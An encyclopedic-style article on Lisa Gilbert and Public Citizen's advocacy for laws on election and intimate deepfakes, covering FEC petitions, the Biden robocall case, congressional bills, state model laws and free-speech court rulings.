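# Lisa Gilbert and Public Citizen on deepfake laws and state AI regulation

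## Who Lisa Gilbert is and how Public Citizen works

Lisa Gilbert is an American lobbyist and campaigner who leads Public Citizen with Robert Weissman. Public Citizen is a consumer and democracy advocacy group in Washington, D.C., founded by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader in 1971. Its older causes include dangerous drugs, unsafe cars and money in politics, and since 2023 it has also campaigned on artificial intelligence. It wants laws on deepfakes, which are images, audio or video generated or altered with AI to show a person saying or doing something they didn't. It also opposes federal attempts to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws.

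Gilbert's background is in lobbying, government ethics and campaign finance. Public Citizen's official biography, *Lisa Gilbert*, does not mention technology. This probably partly explains why much of the AI campaign treats deepfakes as a problem of deceptive advertising and fair elections, issues the group already knew how to lobby on.

### Gilbert's career and coalitions

Before joining Public Citizen, Gilbert was a campaign director and ran outreach drives for social justice and environmental bills on behalf of organisations such as the Human Rights Campaign and the Sierra Club. She was also the democracy advocate at the U.S. Public Interest Research Group (U.S. PIRG), another consumer lobby, where she worked on good government, ethics and campaign finance reform.

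Gilbert joined Public Citizen in 2010, according to The Hill's *Lobbying World*, and became deputy director and then director of Congress Watch, the division that monitors and lobbies Congress. In March 2017 she became vice president of legislative affairs. Public Citizen announced her promotion to executive vice president in 2020. She continued to run the group's lobbying, but also became a prominent spokesperson and helped set the group's priorities. She still held that post when the group took up deepfakes in 2023. In July 2024 Public Citizen made her co-president alongside Weissman, who had been its sole president. Five Democratic members of Congress, including Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Jamie Raskin, sent tributes for the announcement.

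Colleagues and allies praise Gilbert most for building coalitions. The Declaration for American Democracy, which is based and staffed at Public Citizen, presses for changes to voting and campaign finance law. It lobbied for the For the People Act, a large package of such changes that passed the House of Representatives but never the Senate. Not Above the Law campaigns for legal accountability for Donald Trump and his administrations. Gilbert co-chairs it with Brett Edkins of the advocacy group Stand Up America, and they sign its statements together, including one published by Public Citizen that protested a delay in Trump's criminal case in New York. The Clean Budget Coalition works to remove poison pill riders, the unrelated policy changes that members of Congress often attach to spending bills that must pass to keep the government open.

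The Declaration for American Democracy had 160 member organisations in 2020. Public Citizen (2026) put its membership at over 260 and that of Not Above the Law at more than 150. These are the group's own numbers, and membership is a weak measure of influence, since joining a coalition can mean little more than signing its letters. Gilbert's biography names her as the founder of both alliances, but she and Weissman wrote in their January 2026 column that Public Citizen "co-founded" them. The second account is perhaps more likely for alliances of this size.

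In these coalitions, Gilbert assembles a long list of organisations behind one demand, lobbyists take the list to Capitol Hill, and rallies and press conferences add pressure from outside. According to Public Citizen's *Democracy* (2024), the group led more than 70 rallies and press events around the country on the day of Trump's arraignment in August 2023. The budget work has turned out to be unexpectedly useful preparation for AI policy, because the Clean Budget Coalition had spent years learning to spot unrelated provisions in must-pass bills. In late 2025 Republicans tried to add such a provision, which would have overridden state AI laws, to the annual defence bill, as Branch (2025) told a House committee in *From Principles to Policy*.

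### The group's politics and money

Gilbert told The Hill in 2024 that Public Citizen has always presented itself as "unapologetically progressive". On its *About Us* page, the group also promises, "with rare exceptions", to stay out of partisan activity and not to endorse candidates. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a group can hold firm left-wing views without working for a party, but they are harder to reconcile than they were a few years ago. Gilbert and Weissman now write of the "Trump regime" and of a country slipping towards authoritarianism, and Public Citizen was one of ten organisations that anchored the "No Kings" protests of October 2025. InfluenceWatch's *Public Citizen*, a profile on a conservative site that tracks advocacy groups, classifies the group's agenda as "left-of-center advocacy", which is close to how the group describes itself.

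This matters for the AI campaign because deepfake bills need Republican votes in many statehouses. By the end of 2023, such bills had passed in Texas as well as California, so the group's reputation has evidently not kept them from passing. A Republican legislator can want a law against faked campaign videos without caring who drafted it. The same legislator may be much less comfortable with the group's wider complaint that large technology companies buy political influence. In mid-2026, Public Citizen (2026) published a column in which Gilbert and Weissman listed AI corporations among the industries now spending heavily on elections.

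Public Citizen is legally two bodies. Public Citizen Inc. does the lobbying and organising. As a 501(c)(4) under US tax law, it can lobby without a fixed limit. The Public Citizen Foundation is a charity for research and public education. It can accept tax-deductible gifts but may lobby only within limits. Gilbert and Weissman sit on both boards. The Public Citizen Foundation's *Financial Statements* for the year to September 2025 put revenue at $26.7 million, up from $19.9 million the year before, and spending at $17.8 million. Contributions doubled to about $15 million and grants rose by about $2 million, while investment income fell by more than half. Public Citizen Inc. is smaller, with revenue of about $8 million in 2022 by InfluenceWatch's figures. According to Public Citizen's *Annual Report* page, most of the money comes from individual donors and foundation grants, and the group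 takes none from corporations or governments.

This information doesn't show how much Public Citizen spends on AI. The Foundation's accounts have lines for energy, litigation, medicines and trade, among others, but not for AI.

The group claims a million members and supporters. Blue Tent's *Public Citizen*, an older profile for donors, cited the group's own figure of about 500,000. Because "supporters" can be defined loosely, it is hard to know how much of the difference is growth. The profile also says that many of the group's key programmes run on ten people or fewer, and that it makes up for its lack of money by courting journalists and stirring up public anger.

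### The tools

US law allows any person to petition a federal agency to write a rule, and the agency has to respond. This suits a group with a small staff, because a petition requires little beyond lawyers' time, and even one that fails puts the agency's reasons on the record. In 2023, Public Citizen petitioned the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the six-member agency that enforces federal campaign finance law, to act on deepfakes in campaigns. Public Citizen reported that the commissioners voted unanimously that August to move the petition forward for public comment.

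Public Citizen's main tool in the states is the model law, a draft statute that a legislator can introduce with local changes. The group has drafted one for intimate deepfakes. Another, which the group presented to legislators in Alaska, would make it an unfair and deceptive practice for a business not to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI that seems human. Model laws suit part-time legislatures with few staff, but the same wording, and any mistake in it, can appear in several states at once.

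Public Citizen's bill tracker, launched in November 2023, is a public table of deepfake bills that lists each bill's state, number, text and current status. Reporters can use it to turn scattered local votes into a national story, and the lobbyists can use it to tell a hesitant committee how many other states have already acted. For example, in *AI Election Deepfakes*, slides for a Vermont Senate committee, Beller (2025) counted the states that had passed such laws and those that had introduced them.

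Public Citizen makes the same arguments to Congress in testimony and statements for the record. In one statement to a Senate subcommittee, it offered the senators the draft laws it had already given to the states.

Public Citizen also works through the courts. Its Litigation Group filed 24 lawsuits against the second Trump administration in about a year. In one, on behalf of a physicians' organisation, it won an order restoring hundreds of government health webpages. The victories that Gilbert and Weissman listed in January 2026 concern areas such as job training, foreign aid and public data, and none is about AI. The group has mostly worked to get rules on deepfakes written, and it had little to enforce in court until legislatures had written them.

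### Who speaks for the group on AI

Gilbert and Weissman both speak for the organisation as a whole, though Weissman, rather than Gilbert, has often commented on particular deepfakes. Three colleagues do much of the detailed work, and their words are easy to mistake for Gilbert's when a news report attributes them only to "Public Citizen".

Ilana Beller began working on the subject as an organiser in Public Citizen's democracy campaign and is now the group's director of state AI governance and technology. Her staff page, Public Citizen's *Ilana Beller*, credits her with direct involvement in passing more than 45 state AI laws and with working alongside legislators of both parties. "Direct involvement" could mean anything from drafting a bill to testifying once, so the figure is a better indication of how widely she has worked than of how many laws exist because of her.

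J.B. Branch, a lawyer, covers Congress and the federal agencies. He was the group's "Big Tech accountability advocate" when he testified to the House Financial Services Committee in December 2025, and the Berkman Klein Center's *JB Branch* profile now lists him as director of federal AI governance and technology policy. In that testimony, he said the group had been at the forefront of responsible AI "long before ChatGPT became mainstream". The group was early, but the earliest report he cited for this dates from April 2023, when ChatGPT had been public for almost five months and was already famous.

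Craig Holman is Public Citizen's Capitol Hill lobbyist on ethics, lobbying and campaign finance rules, according to the group's *Craig Holman* page. He had worked on those subjects for decades, partly at the Brennan Center for Justice in New York, before anyone applied them to AI. He co-wrote the group's comments to the FEC.

### Deepfakes, preemption and the division of powers

The term "deepfake" covers both a recording that uses a company director's cloned voice to tell a clerk to wire money abroad and a harmless film clip with one actor's face put on another. Public Citizen wants laws on narrower classes of deepfakes.

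An election deepfake is a deepfake of a candidate or other political figure, made to mislead voters. Public Citizen's own example is an AI-generated video of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas, which the Senate Republicans' campaign committee posted online. In the group's *Talarico Deepfake Proves Urgent Need for Federal AI Protections*, Weissman called the video a disgrace and complained that its "AI generated" watermark was "all but invisible". Such a watermark makes intent hard to judge, because having any label is some evidence against an intent to mislead, but making it unreadable is some evidence for it. Holman (2025), in *The Nature and Risks of AI-Generated Deepfakes in Political Communications*, leaves intent out of his definition and requires only that realistic AI content in a political message depict a candidate or party representative saying or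 doing something that never happened. That definition would also cover a convincing parody, which is presumably why Beller's Vermont slides make a separate exception for satire.

An intimate deepfake is a sexual or nude deepfake of a real person, made or shared without that person's consent, such as a fake nude that a student makes from a classmate's photograph. It harms the person in the picture, rather than voters or campaigns, even if no one believes the image is real. Branch has pushed for the federal government to stop using Grok, the AI system from Elon Musk's company, partly because it generated nonconsensual images of women and children, as he explained in Public Citizen's *Get to Know J.B. Branch* (2026).

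Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The NO FAKES Act, a bill in Congress on digital replicas of people, would preempt similar future state laws but leave most existing ones in place, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's analysis, *As Deepfakes Proliferate, Legal Protections Struggle to Keep Pace*. Much of Public Citizen's position depends on Branch's distinction between a federal floor, a minimum that states may exceed, and a federal ceiling, which they may not exceed. The group wants a floor. In Branch's terms, the 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years was a ceiling, and it included no federal protections.

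The argument can continue because American law divides these subjects between the federal government and the states. States run elections and regulate campaigns for state and local office, while Congress can override state rules for congressional elections and the FEC enforces campaign finance law for federal candidates only. Consumer protection is shared. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general both pursue unfair and deceptive business practices, and states may add protections unless Congress preempts them. So even a successful federal bill can leave much uncovered. Politico Pro's *Onboarding AI into the Workplace* (2024) pointed this out about the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, a bipartisan proposal to ban deepfakes of federal candidates. A faked video of a candidate for governor would still be a matter for that state's legislature.

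## Federal rules on election deepfakes and cloned voices

Public Citizen first sought a federal rule on election deepfakes under existing law. The Federal Election Campaign Act's ban on fraudulent misrepresentation, 52 U.S.C. § 30124(a), prohibits a federal candidate, or a candidate's employee or agent, from falsely posing as speaking, writing or acting "for or on behalf of" another candidate or party on a matter that damages them. In Public Citizen's *Petition for Rulemaking to Clarify that the Law Against ‘Fraudulent Misrepresentation’*, Weissman and Holman asked the FEC to confirm that this ban applies to deliberately false AI content in campaign ads.

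### The petition to the FEC

The FEC received the petition on 16 May 2023 and rejected it on 22 June, when the commissioners split 3–3 along party lines over whether even to invite public comment. Common Dreams' *'Shocking Failure'* (2023) reported that Allen Dickerson, a Republican commissioner, thought the agency had no jurisdiction and wanted Congress to expand its authority. The Democrats answered that the FEC doesn't usually refuse to take comments, and that comments might have helped settle the jurisdiction question. Another objection, a technical one, was that the petition hadn't cited the regulation it would change.

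Public Citizen filed a new petition on 13 July that named the regulation and, unlike the first, exempted AI content with a clear and conspicuous disclosure. Gilbert predicted "an unprecedented onslaught of misinformation and disinformation" in the 2024 elections if the FEC failed to act at once. "All we are asking for is honesty," she said in a statement that Common Dreams quoted, and she thought both parties should find that easy to support.

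This time the commissioners voted unanimously to take comments, and the FEC received more than 2,000. In January 2024 Sean Cooksey, the FEC's Republican chairman, denied that the agency was moving slowly and expected a decision by early summer, according to The Hill's *Fake Biden robocall ‘tip of the iceberg’ for AI election misinformation*. On 19 September, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, the commissioners voted to adopt an interpretive rule instead of a new regulation. An interpretive rule states how an agency reads existing law and creates no new duties. In *Commission approves Notification of Disposition, Interpretive Rule on artificial intelligence* (2024), the FEC described § 30124 as "technology neutral". It applies to fraud by AI just as it does to fraud by forged signature, and the FEC would keep judging particular technologies case by case.

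In Public Citizen's response, Gilbert called the FEC's wait-and-see approach "both spineless and shameful" and said of the interpretive rule, "This is not action. And it is not enough." She had a point, because even Cooksey, who opposed the petition, agreed that the statute already covers AI content that meets its definition of fraud. The rule left open the disputed question of whether a candidate who fakes a video of an opponent meets that definition.

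Gilbert also said that a single credible deepfake could "irreparably damage our elections and our democracy", which is harder to support. Public Citizen's comments to the FEC (2023) cited Paul Vallas, who lost the Chicago mayoral race after a cloned version of his voice seemed to condone police brutality, and fake audio clips late in Slovakia's 2023 election. Neither case shows that the fake changed the result.

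### Speaking "for" an opponent

The same comments, which Weissman and Holman signed, contain the group's fullest legal argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. A candidate breaks the law by fraudulently posing as someone who speaks or acts for an opponent, in a way that damages the opponent.
2. A deepfake puts words in the opponent's mouth. The real speaker is the candidate who made it, so that candidate is speaking "for" the opponent.
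3. This is fraudulent, because the opponent never said the words and the maker wants voters to believe otherwise.
4. The maker intends it to damage the opponent.
5. So a candidate who publishes such a deepfake breaks existing law.

Most of the dispute is about step 2. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Sean J. Cooksey* replied that the statute covers only lies about who a message comes from. The word "for" in the statute can mean "in the place of", as Public Citizen's argument requires, or "with the authority of", as Cooksey read it. The section's title, "Fraudulent misrepresentation of campaign authority", favours Cooksey's reading.

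Suppose candidate A posts a realistic fake video in which candidate B admits to taking a bribe, and marks it "paid for by A". On Cooksey's reading, A has not broken this law. No one would think B's campaign had released the video, and the FEC has generally accepted a proper disclaimer as a defense. In 1993, for example, it found no fraud in a satirical Republican mailer that attributed invented statements to a candidate, because the mailer identified its real source. B could still sue for defamation in state court.

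Public Citizen's reading is that A has broken the law. "Paid for by A" identifies who is distributing the video but doesn't disclose that B never said the words, so voters could reasonably conclude that A had found a real recording. The group relied on Lee Goodman, a former Republican commissioner, who wrote in 2018 that a disclaimer can fail if the message keeps up the confusion about who is speaking. Public Citizen would agree that there was no fraud if A had added a prominent notice that AI had generated the video and that B never said this.

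Cooksey's reading of the statute seems more natural, given its title and the earlier cases, but the distinction he drew is narrow. He cited the FEC's own example of an offence, in which a candidate sends out damaging letters and falsely attributes them to an opponent. A fake video of the opponent speaking is not obviously very different from a letter with the opponent's name at the bottom. The disclaimer cases also have limits, since the FEC pursued a Republican campaign over a letter on the Orange County Democrats' letterhead even though the envelope named the real sender in very small print on the back flap.

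Cooksey also argued that the FEC lacked the expertise to write a rule and had little evidence to base one on. No enforcement case about AI had come before it, and he thought the worries were mostly theoretical. His point about evidence is now out of date. By 11 October 2026, campaigns and groups had spent $137 million on 220 AI-generated political ads, according to a Wesleyan Media Project count reported in Raw Story's *‘Want some crack?’* (2026). Not all of these will be deepfakes, since an ad can use AI for its scenery or its narrator.

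Cooksey argued that a rule against deceptive AI ads would restrict political speech because of its content. Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to use the least restrictive means available, and a disclosure requirement is less restrictive than a ban. But the second petition already exempted clearly labelled fakes, so it was closer to a disclosure requirement than he acknowledged.

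Public Citizen itself answered that the First Amendment protects many lies but not fraud. The usual remedy for a false claim is a true one. Someone whose views are misstated can correct the record, but the target of a fake video can offer only a self-interested denial against what voters think they saw.

Public Citizen conceded in its comments that a rule "will not address abuses by outside groups", because § 30124(a) covers only candidates and their employees or agents. An independent political committee could run A's video without breaking the rule. Public Citizen still thought a rule was worth having, since many of the early fakes came from candidates. In 2023, for example, Ron DeSantis's campaign posted fake images of Donald Trump hugging Anthony Fauci.

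Gilbert has also condemned fakes that no reading of § 30124 would cover. During the 2024 campaign, Trump posted AI-generated images of the singer Taylor Swift and her fans appearing to endorse him. In Public Citizen's *Trump’s Taylor Swift Deepfakes Are (Yet Another) Reminder of Urgent Need*, Gilbert called them an example of AI's power to create "misinformation that deceives and defrauds voters". Section 30124 would not apply because Swift was neither a candidate nor a party representative, so Trump was not posing as one.

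### The Biden robocalls in New Hampshire

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like President Biden's voice, telling them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, wrote the script and included "malarkey", a favourite word of Biden's. A street magician made the recording with voice-cloning software for $150. Kramer falsified the caller ID so the calls seemed to come from a former state Democratic chair who was helping to run a write-in campaign for Biden. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) counted 9,581 calls.

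In Public Citizen's *New Hampshire Deepfake of Biden Shows Danger of AI in Elections*, Weissman said "the political deepfake moment is here." He wanted the FEC to issue its rule and Congress to pass a law, but he thought it would be foolish to count on Congress.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls and broadcasting, moved much faster than the FEC. On 8 February it ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts robocalls. Offenders could be fined more than $23,000 a call, according to PBS's *FCC bans AI generated voices in robocalls that can deceive voters*. Weissman thanked the agency but noted in Public Citizen's *FCC Bans Deepfake Robocalls But Can’t Solve the Larger Problem* that the Act's ban on artificial voices generally doesn't apply to non-commercial calls, so it would miss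 many calls about elections.

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million for falsifying the caller ID, not for imitating Biden's voice. This charge would have failed if he had used his own number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million. In Public Citizen's *FCC’s Enforcement Action Exemplifies How Agencies Should React to Deepfakes*, Weissman contrasted that settlement with the FEC's "regulatory malpractice."

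New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer on 11 counts of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate. He admitted to creating the calls and told the jury he meant them as a warning about AI. The jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025, according to NHPR's *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty* (2025). Five months later, in a lawsuit by the League of Women Voters, a federal judge ordered him to pay $7,500 to each of three voters and barred him from making such calls anywhere in the country. Kramer, who had not appeared in court, said he would not pay, and he has also refused to pay the FCC's fine, according to AP's *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*.

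When New Hampshire indicted Kramer, Weissman said the state could do so because the calls were meant to stop people from voting. He argued in Public Citizen's *NH Deepfake Indictment Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call* that most political deepfakes only misrepresent a candidate and break no existing law. Kramer's acquittal suggests that even cases involving voter suppression are hard to win. The verdict may have had little to do with AI, though, because Kramer also argued that voter suppression law didn't apply to this primary, which the national party had not sanctioned and which he called a meaningless straw poll.

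The FCC then proposed requiring political ads on radio and television to disclose AI content. The rule would not have covered ads that run only online. Public Citizen supported the proposal but wanted the label only on content that AI had wholly or mainly generated or significantly edited, so that it wouldn't appear on virtually every ad. In Public Citizen's 2025 statement to a Senate subcommittee, however, Branch asked for clear labels on "all AI-generated content". The FCC was still developing its AI rules when Trump won the 2024 election, and it has since appeared to favor looser regulation.

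### The bills in Congress

The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would fill the gap that Public Citizen conceded by forbidding anyone, not just candidates, to knowingly distribute materially deceptive AI-generated audio or images of a federal candidate to influence an election or raise money. The candidate could ask a court to order the material's removal and award damages. The AI Transparency in Elections Act would instead require a disclaimer on political ads substantially generated by AI. The REAL Political Advertisements Act, a 2023 bill, would also require disclaimers, and would have the FEC define AI-generated content and decide how the disclaimers should work.

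Cooksey cited such bills as evidence that the FEC had no authority to act on its own. This argument is fairly weak, because a ban that applies to everyone would need a new law even if Public Citizen was right about candidates.

In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved both the ban and the AI Transparency in Elections Act by 9 votes to 2, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2024), an advocacy group that supported them. Gilbert then urged the full Senate to pass them. In Public Citizen's *Senate Must Immediately Pass Sen. Klobuchar’s AI and Elections Bills*, she described federal regulation of deepfakes as "currently nonexistent" and said deepfakes could "distort election results" and help candidates deny that genuine recordings were real. Neither bill would do much about this last danger, because a candidate could still claim that a genuine recording was an unlabeled fake.

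Americans for Prosperity, a conservative advocacy group, opposed the bills. Czerniawski and Blackburn (2024), in *Testimony*, argued on its behalf that the definition of deceptive media in the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act was so vague that it might cover software that smooths a candidate's wrinkles or a filter that gives a video an ominous tone. They objected to the act's "reasonable person" test for deception because partisans disagree about what is deceptive. They also feared that candidates would use the new right to sue to tie up rivals, bloggers and ordinary social media users in court. They said disclaimers could take as long as the message in a ten-second ad.

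The wrinkles example is weak because the bill covers only "materially" deceptive content. The "reasonable person" objection isn't much stronger, since a federal court has already used a similar test, whether a message would deceive people "of ordinary prudence", in a fundraising case under § 30124. The worry about lawsuits is more serious, because a candidate could sue a small blogger in October and get a post taken down without winning the case. Czerniawski and Blackburn also argued that the New Hampshire case proved existing law was working, because investigators had found the source of the calls within three weeks. That argument was reasonable in May 2024, but it looks much weaker now that Kramer has been tried without being convicted and has paid neither of his two penalties.

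Neither bill became law before that Congress ended in January 2025. Newer proposals in the present Congress include a ban on false AI content meant to stop people from voting, described in the *FAIR Elections Act 119th Summary* from the Office of Senator Merkley. That ban would fit Kramer's calls better than it would fit most election deepfakes. Any bill that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

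Democrats won nine Senate seats in November 2026 and will control the chamber, which should make it easier to bring a bill to a vote. A bill would still normally need 60 Senate votes, and Trump could veto it.

### Whether a label is enough

Both the second petition and the AI Transparency in Elections Act are based on the assumption that a label removes most or all of the deception. Two recent Senate campaigns show that this depends heavily on the details of the label.

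In November 2025 the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman running for the Senate in Georgia, released a fake video of the Democratic senator Jon Ossoff, made from his official Senate portrait (Murphy, *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one*, 2025). It showed Ossoff mocking farmers and defending a government shutdown (CBS News, *Georgia Rep. Mike Collins' campaign uses AI-generated deepfake of Senator Jon Ossoff*, 2025). This is almost exactly the case of candidate A and candidate B. Collins's campaign posted the video on its own account, so on Cooksey's reading it would not break the federal rule, because the source was clear. Public Citizen would ask whether viewers could easily see that the video was fake.

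The Senate Republicans' March 2026 video of James Talarico is a better test of labels. In the ad, which runs nearly a minute and a half, an AI-generated Talarico reads out old social media posts. The posts were real, but the ad added invented asides such as "oh, this one is so touching", and there is no evidence that he ever said them, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. A narrator calls the ad a "dramatic reading", and the words "AI GENERATED" stay on screen for almost all of it, but in small, mostly faint text in a bottom corner.

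The ad carried a label for nearly its whole length, but Weissman still thought it was designed to deceive. If he was right, a law requiring a label would achieve little unless it also set the label's size, contrast and position. The ad also used Talarico's real posts, so he could not simply call it false, and viewers can't tell from an "AI generated" label which words are his.

Sandra Cai, the founder of a deepfake detection company, said after the 2026 ads that labels are "easy to miss", Common Dreams reported. She has a commercial interest in the issue, but her point is hard to dispute in the case of the Talarico ad. Neither she nor Weissman gave any figure for how many viewers missed the label.

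The rule Public Citizen wanted in 2023 might not have covered this ad anyway, since a party committee made it rather than a rival candidate. Tuquero (2026) reported in *How James Talarico’s opponents use AI to boost false claims* that a conservative nonprofit released more AI-generated ads against Talarico later in the campaign. Public Citizen had conceded that the rule would not cover ads like these.

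### The FEC without a quorum

The FEC, which handles civil enforcement, could not have enforced even a clear federal rule in 2026. It needs four commissioners to issue rules or approve enforcement, and it lost that quorum in the spring of 2025 after Trump fired one commissioner and others resigned. By the midterms it had two members, both Democrats. As Garrett (2025) explained in a report for Congress, campaign finance law stayed in force and the Justice Department could still bring criminal cases. But the FEC could not act on complaints. It now has more than 300 enforcement cases waiting, and about a third are close to the five-year limit for civil penalties.

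The FEC may soon regain its quorum. On 1 December 2026 the Senate Rules Committee approved two Republican nominees, Ashley Stow and Andrew Woodson, on a party-line vote (Greenwood, 2026, *Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote*). On the morning of 7 December, Greenwood (2026) reported in *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* that the full Senate was due to vote that evening and seemed likely to confirm them. The FEC would then have four members, two from each party. A new regulation takes four votes, so Public Citizen would have to persuade all four members if it petitioned again.

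## State laws on election deepfakes and laws on intimate deepfakes

State legislatures passed their own laws while the FEC declined to write a rule. About 30 states now have laws on election deepfakes, and nearly all have laws on intimate deepfakes. Public Citizen has drafted a model law and keeps a public tracker for each subject. Beller, rather than Gilbert, has usually spoken for the group on state laws. Both kinds of law are popular with legislators, but judges have been much harder on the election laws.

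### The model law on election deepfakes

Public Citizen's *Model State Law on Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes in Election Communications* prohibits any person, company or committee from distributing an unlabelled, deceptive deepfake of a candidate or party in the 90 days before an election. It would therefore apply to the outside groups that the FEC petition could not cover.

The deepfake must be intended to injure the candidate's or party's reputation or otherwise deceive a voter. A reasonable person must also believe that it shows something that really happened, or get a fundamentally different impression from it than from the original recording. So a genuine video slowed down to make a candidate sound drunk could count.

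Distributors can avoid liability by adding a label that says "This video has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence." In a video, the label must stay on screen throughout, in text that an average viewer can easily read. In an audio clip, it must be read aloud at the start and end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings. The small, faint label on the Senate Republicans' ad about James Talarico would probably not meet the video requirement.

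Satire and parody are exempt and need no label. News outlets may show a deepfake if they make clear that it is false or in doubt. Broadcasters are also exempt if they made a good-faith effort to check a paid ad, or if federal law requires them to air it.

The candidate in the deepfake can ask a court to stop its publication, and the state's election agency can impose fines of up to $1,000 in an ordinary case, $5,000 if the distributor intended violence and $10,000 for a repeat offence within five years. A Senate campaign could easily afford these fines, so the court order is probably the stronger remedy.

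The model law has some weak points. It applies to anyone who "knows or should have known", which could include a careless reposter, although Beller (2025), in the slides *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots* for Alaska's legislators, wrote that such laws cover only people who knowingly circulate a deepfake. It also covers fakes made with any "digital technology", so someone who used ordinary editing software would need a label that wrongly mentions AI. The 90-day window is short and would probably not have covered the Talarico video, which came out in March 2026, nearly eight months before the general election.

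### How many states have acted

Only five states had laws on election deepfakes before 2024: Texas, California, Minnesota, Washington and Michigan. Montana became the 25th in May 2025, according to Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*. Maryland became the 30th a year later, according to the group's *30 States Now Have Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes*, and Louisiana followed in June 2026.

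In August 2026 the National Conference of State Legislatures counted only 29 states with laws in effect, plus two, California and Hawaii, whose laws courts had permanently blocked, according to Axios' *Voters face uneven AI deepfake protections*. Its count differs from Public Citizen's mainly because of how each treats those two states. Public Citizen's *Tracker* of election bills lists unexpired laws in 32 states, including both, so the group's total of 31 after Louisiana seems to include California but not Hawaii. Without California the total would be 30, one more than the Conference's, probably because the two groups disagree about whether one particular law counts.

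California may still belong on the list, because the main court order there protects only the people who sued, and the tracker lists other California laws on the subject.

Public Citizen says bills have had support from both parties in every state where they passed. This is plausible, since those states include Alabama, Idaho and Florida as well as New York and Oregon. The group also offers experts to adapt its drafts to a particular state. Beller presented the idea to Vermont senators in February 2025, and their bill became law in March 2026. Alaska legislators removed the election deepfake provision from a bill before passing the bill. It is hard to know how much difference her work made in either state.

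Republican governors vetoed bills that their legislatures had passed, two in Louisiana in June 2024 and two in Virginia in March 2025. Louisiana enacted a different bill two years after its vetoes, but Virginia still has no law.

Most of these laws require disclosure, as Public Citizen's model does. Some states ban deceptive deepfakes even if they carry a label. Minnesota's ban applies for 90 days before an election and Texas's for 30, while Maryland's applies all year. MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI-Generated Election Content* also classes Oregon's law as a ban, though Axios does not. Disclosure rules also vary by state; Colorado, for example, requires the file's metadata to record which tool made the deepfake and when.

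### The free speech rulings

The free speech objection to election deepfake laws is strong. American free speech law has no general exception for lies. States can punish defamation and fraud, but these are old, narrow categories that usually require the lie to have hurt someone. An election deepfake law punishes a falsehood about a politician because of what voters might do after seeing it. Someone has to decide which political messages are deceptive, and an official or the politician's own lawyers may bring the case. People may drop a joke or a criticism rather than risk a case.

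Christopher Kohls made a parody campaign ad with a computer-generated version of Kamala Harris's voice. He then challenged AB 2839, a 2024 California law on "materially deceptive" election content, alongside the satirical website The Babylon Bee and another humorist. Federal district judge Mendez (2025) ruled for them in *Kohls v. Bonta*. He agreed that California had a compelling interest in protecting its elections. But the law had to pass strict scrutiny because it restricted speech based on its content, and he found that California had not used the least restrictive means.

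Mendez's main complaint was that the law covered too much. It applied to content that was merely "reasonably likely" to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects, and almost anyone who received the content could sue. It also punished fakes that hurt candidates but not fakes that helped them. He thought California could have limited the law to lies about when, where and how to vote, or to falsehoods that actually interfere with or intimidate voters. The state could also have allowed only candidates who had suffered actual harm to sue, or relied on fact-checking and public education.

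California exempted satire only if it carried a label, and in many videos the label would have filled the screen. Mendez said this would "kill the joke." He also found the law too vague. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others, so no one could predict whether it would harm the candidate. Even the state's lawyer would not say whether Kohls's video broke the law.

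Mendez (2025) separately barred California from enforcing AB 2655 against X and the video site Rumble. The law required social media platforms to block election deepfakes. The order left the companies' free speech claims undecided.

The Hawaii ruling is worse for Public Citizen, because Hawaii's Act 191 exempted any deepfake with a proper label. In January 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii permanently barred the state from enforcing the act (*Order (1) Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Judge Shanlyn Park treated the label as compelled speech, since a speaker had to add the state's message or risk prosecution, so the label requirement also had to pass strict scrutiny. The label was also unusually demanding, because its text had to be as large as the largest text in the video and the speaker had to cite the original recordings.

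Park thought Hawaii could have answered false content with true content, or taught voters to spot fakes. The state's own expert agreed that such teaching would help and objected mainly that it would cost more than a ban. Park also found the law far too broad. The state's lawyer conceded that it could cover a private message that only one person saw. Calvert (2026), in *Regulating Political Deepfakes*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, welcomed the ruling as a victory for satire.

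Both judges rely heavily on correcting lies after they appear, which is the least convincing part of their reasoning. A correction won't help much against a fake released the night before an election. Hawaii's expert made a similar point about how quickly deepfakes spread. The other side's expert replied that written misinformation also spreads quickly, and the law mostly tolerates it. Much of the disagreement is over whether seeing and hearing a candidate differs enough from reading a false claim to justify a special rule. Public Citizen thinks it does, but the two judges were not persuaded.

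Minnesota's law is harsher because labelling a deepfake is no defence, but it is still in force. The statute, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026), makes it a crime to spread an election deepfake without the depicted person's consent. Kohls challenged this law too, with Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had shared his video. Colloton (2026), writing for a federal appeals court, upheld a lower court's refusal to block the law while the case continues. Franson had waited 16 months to ask for the block, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). The court also found that Kohls had no standing because the ban did not cover his ad, whose title marked it as a parody. His lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2026) objected that the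 title doesn't appear in the video itself and asked the full court to rehear the case.

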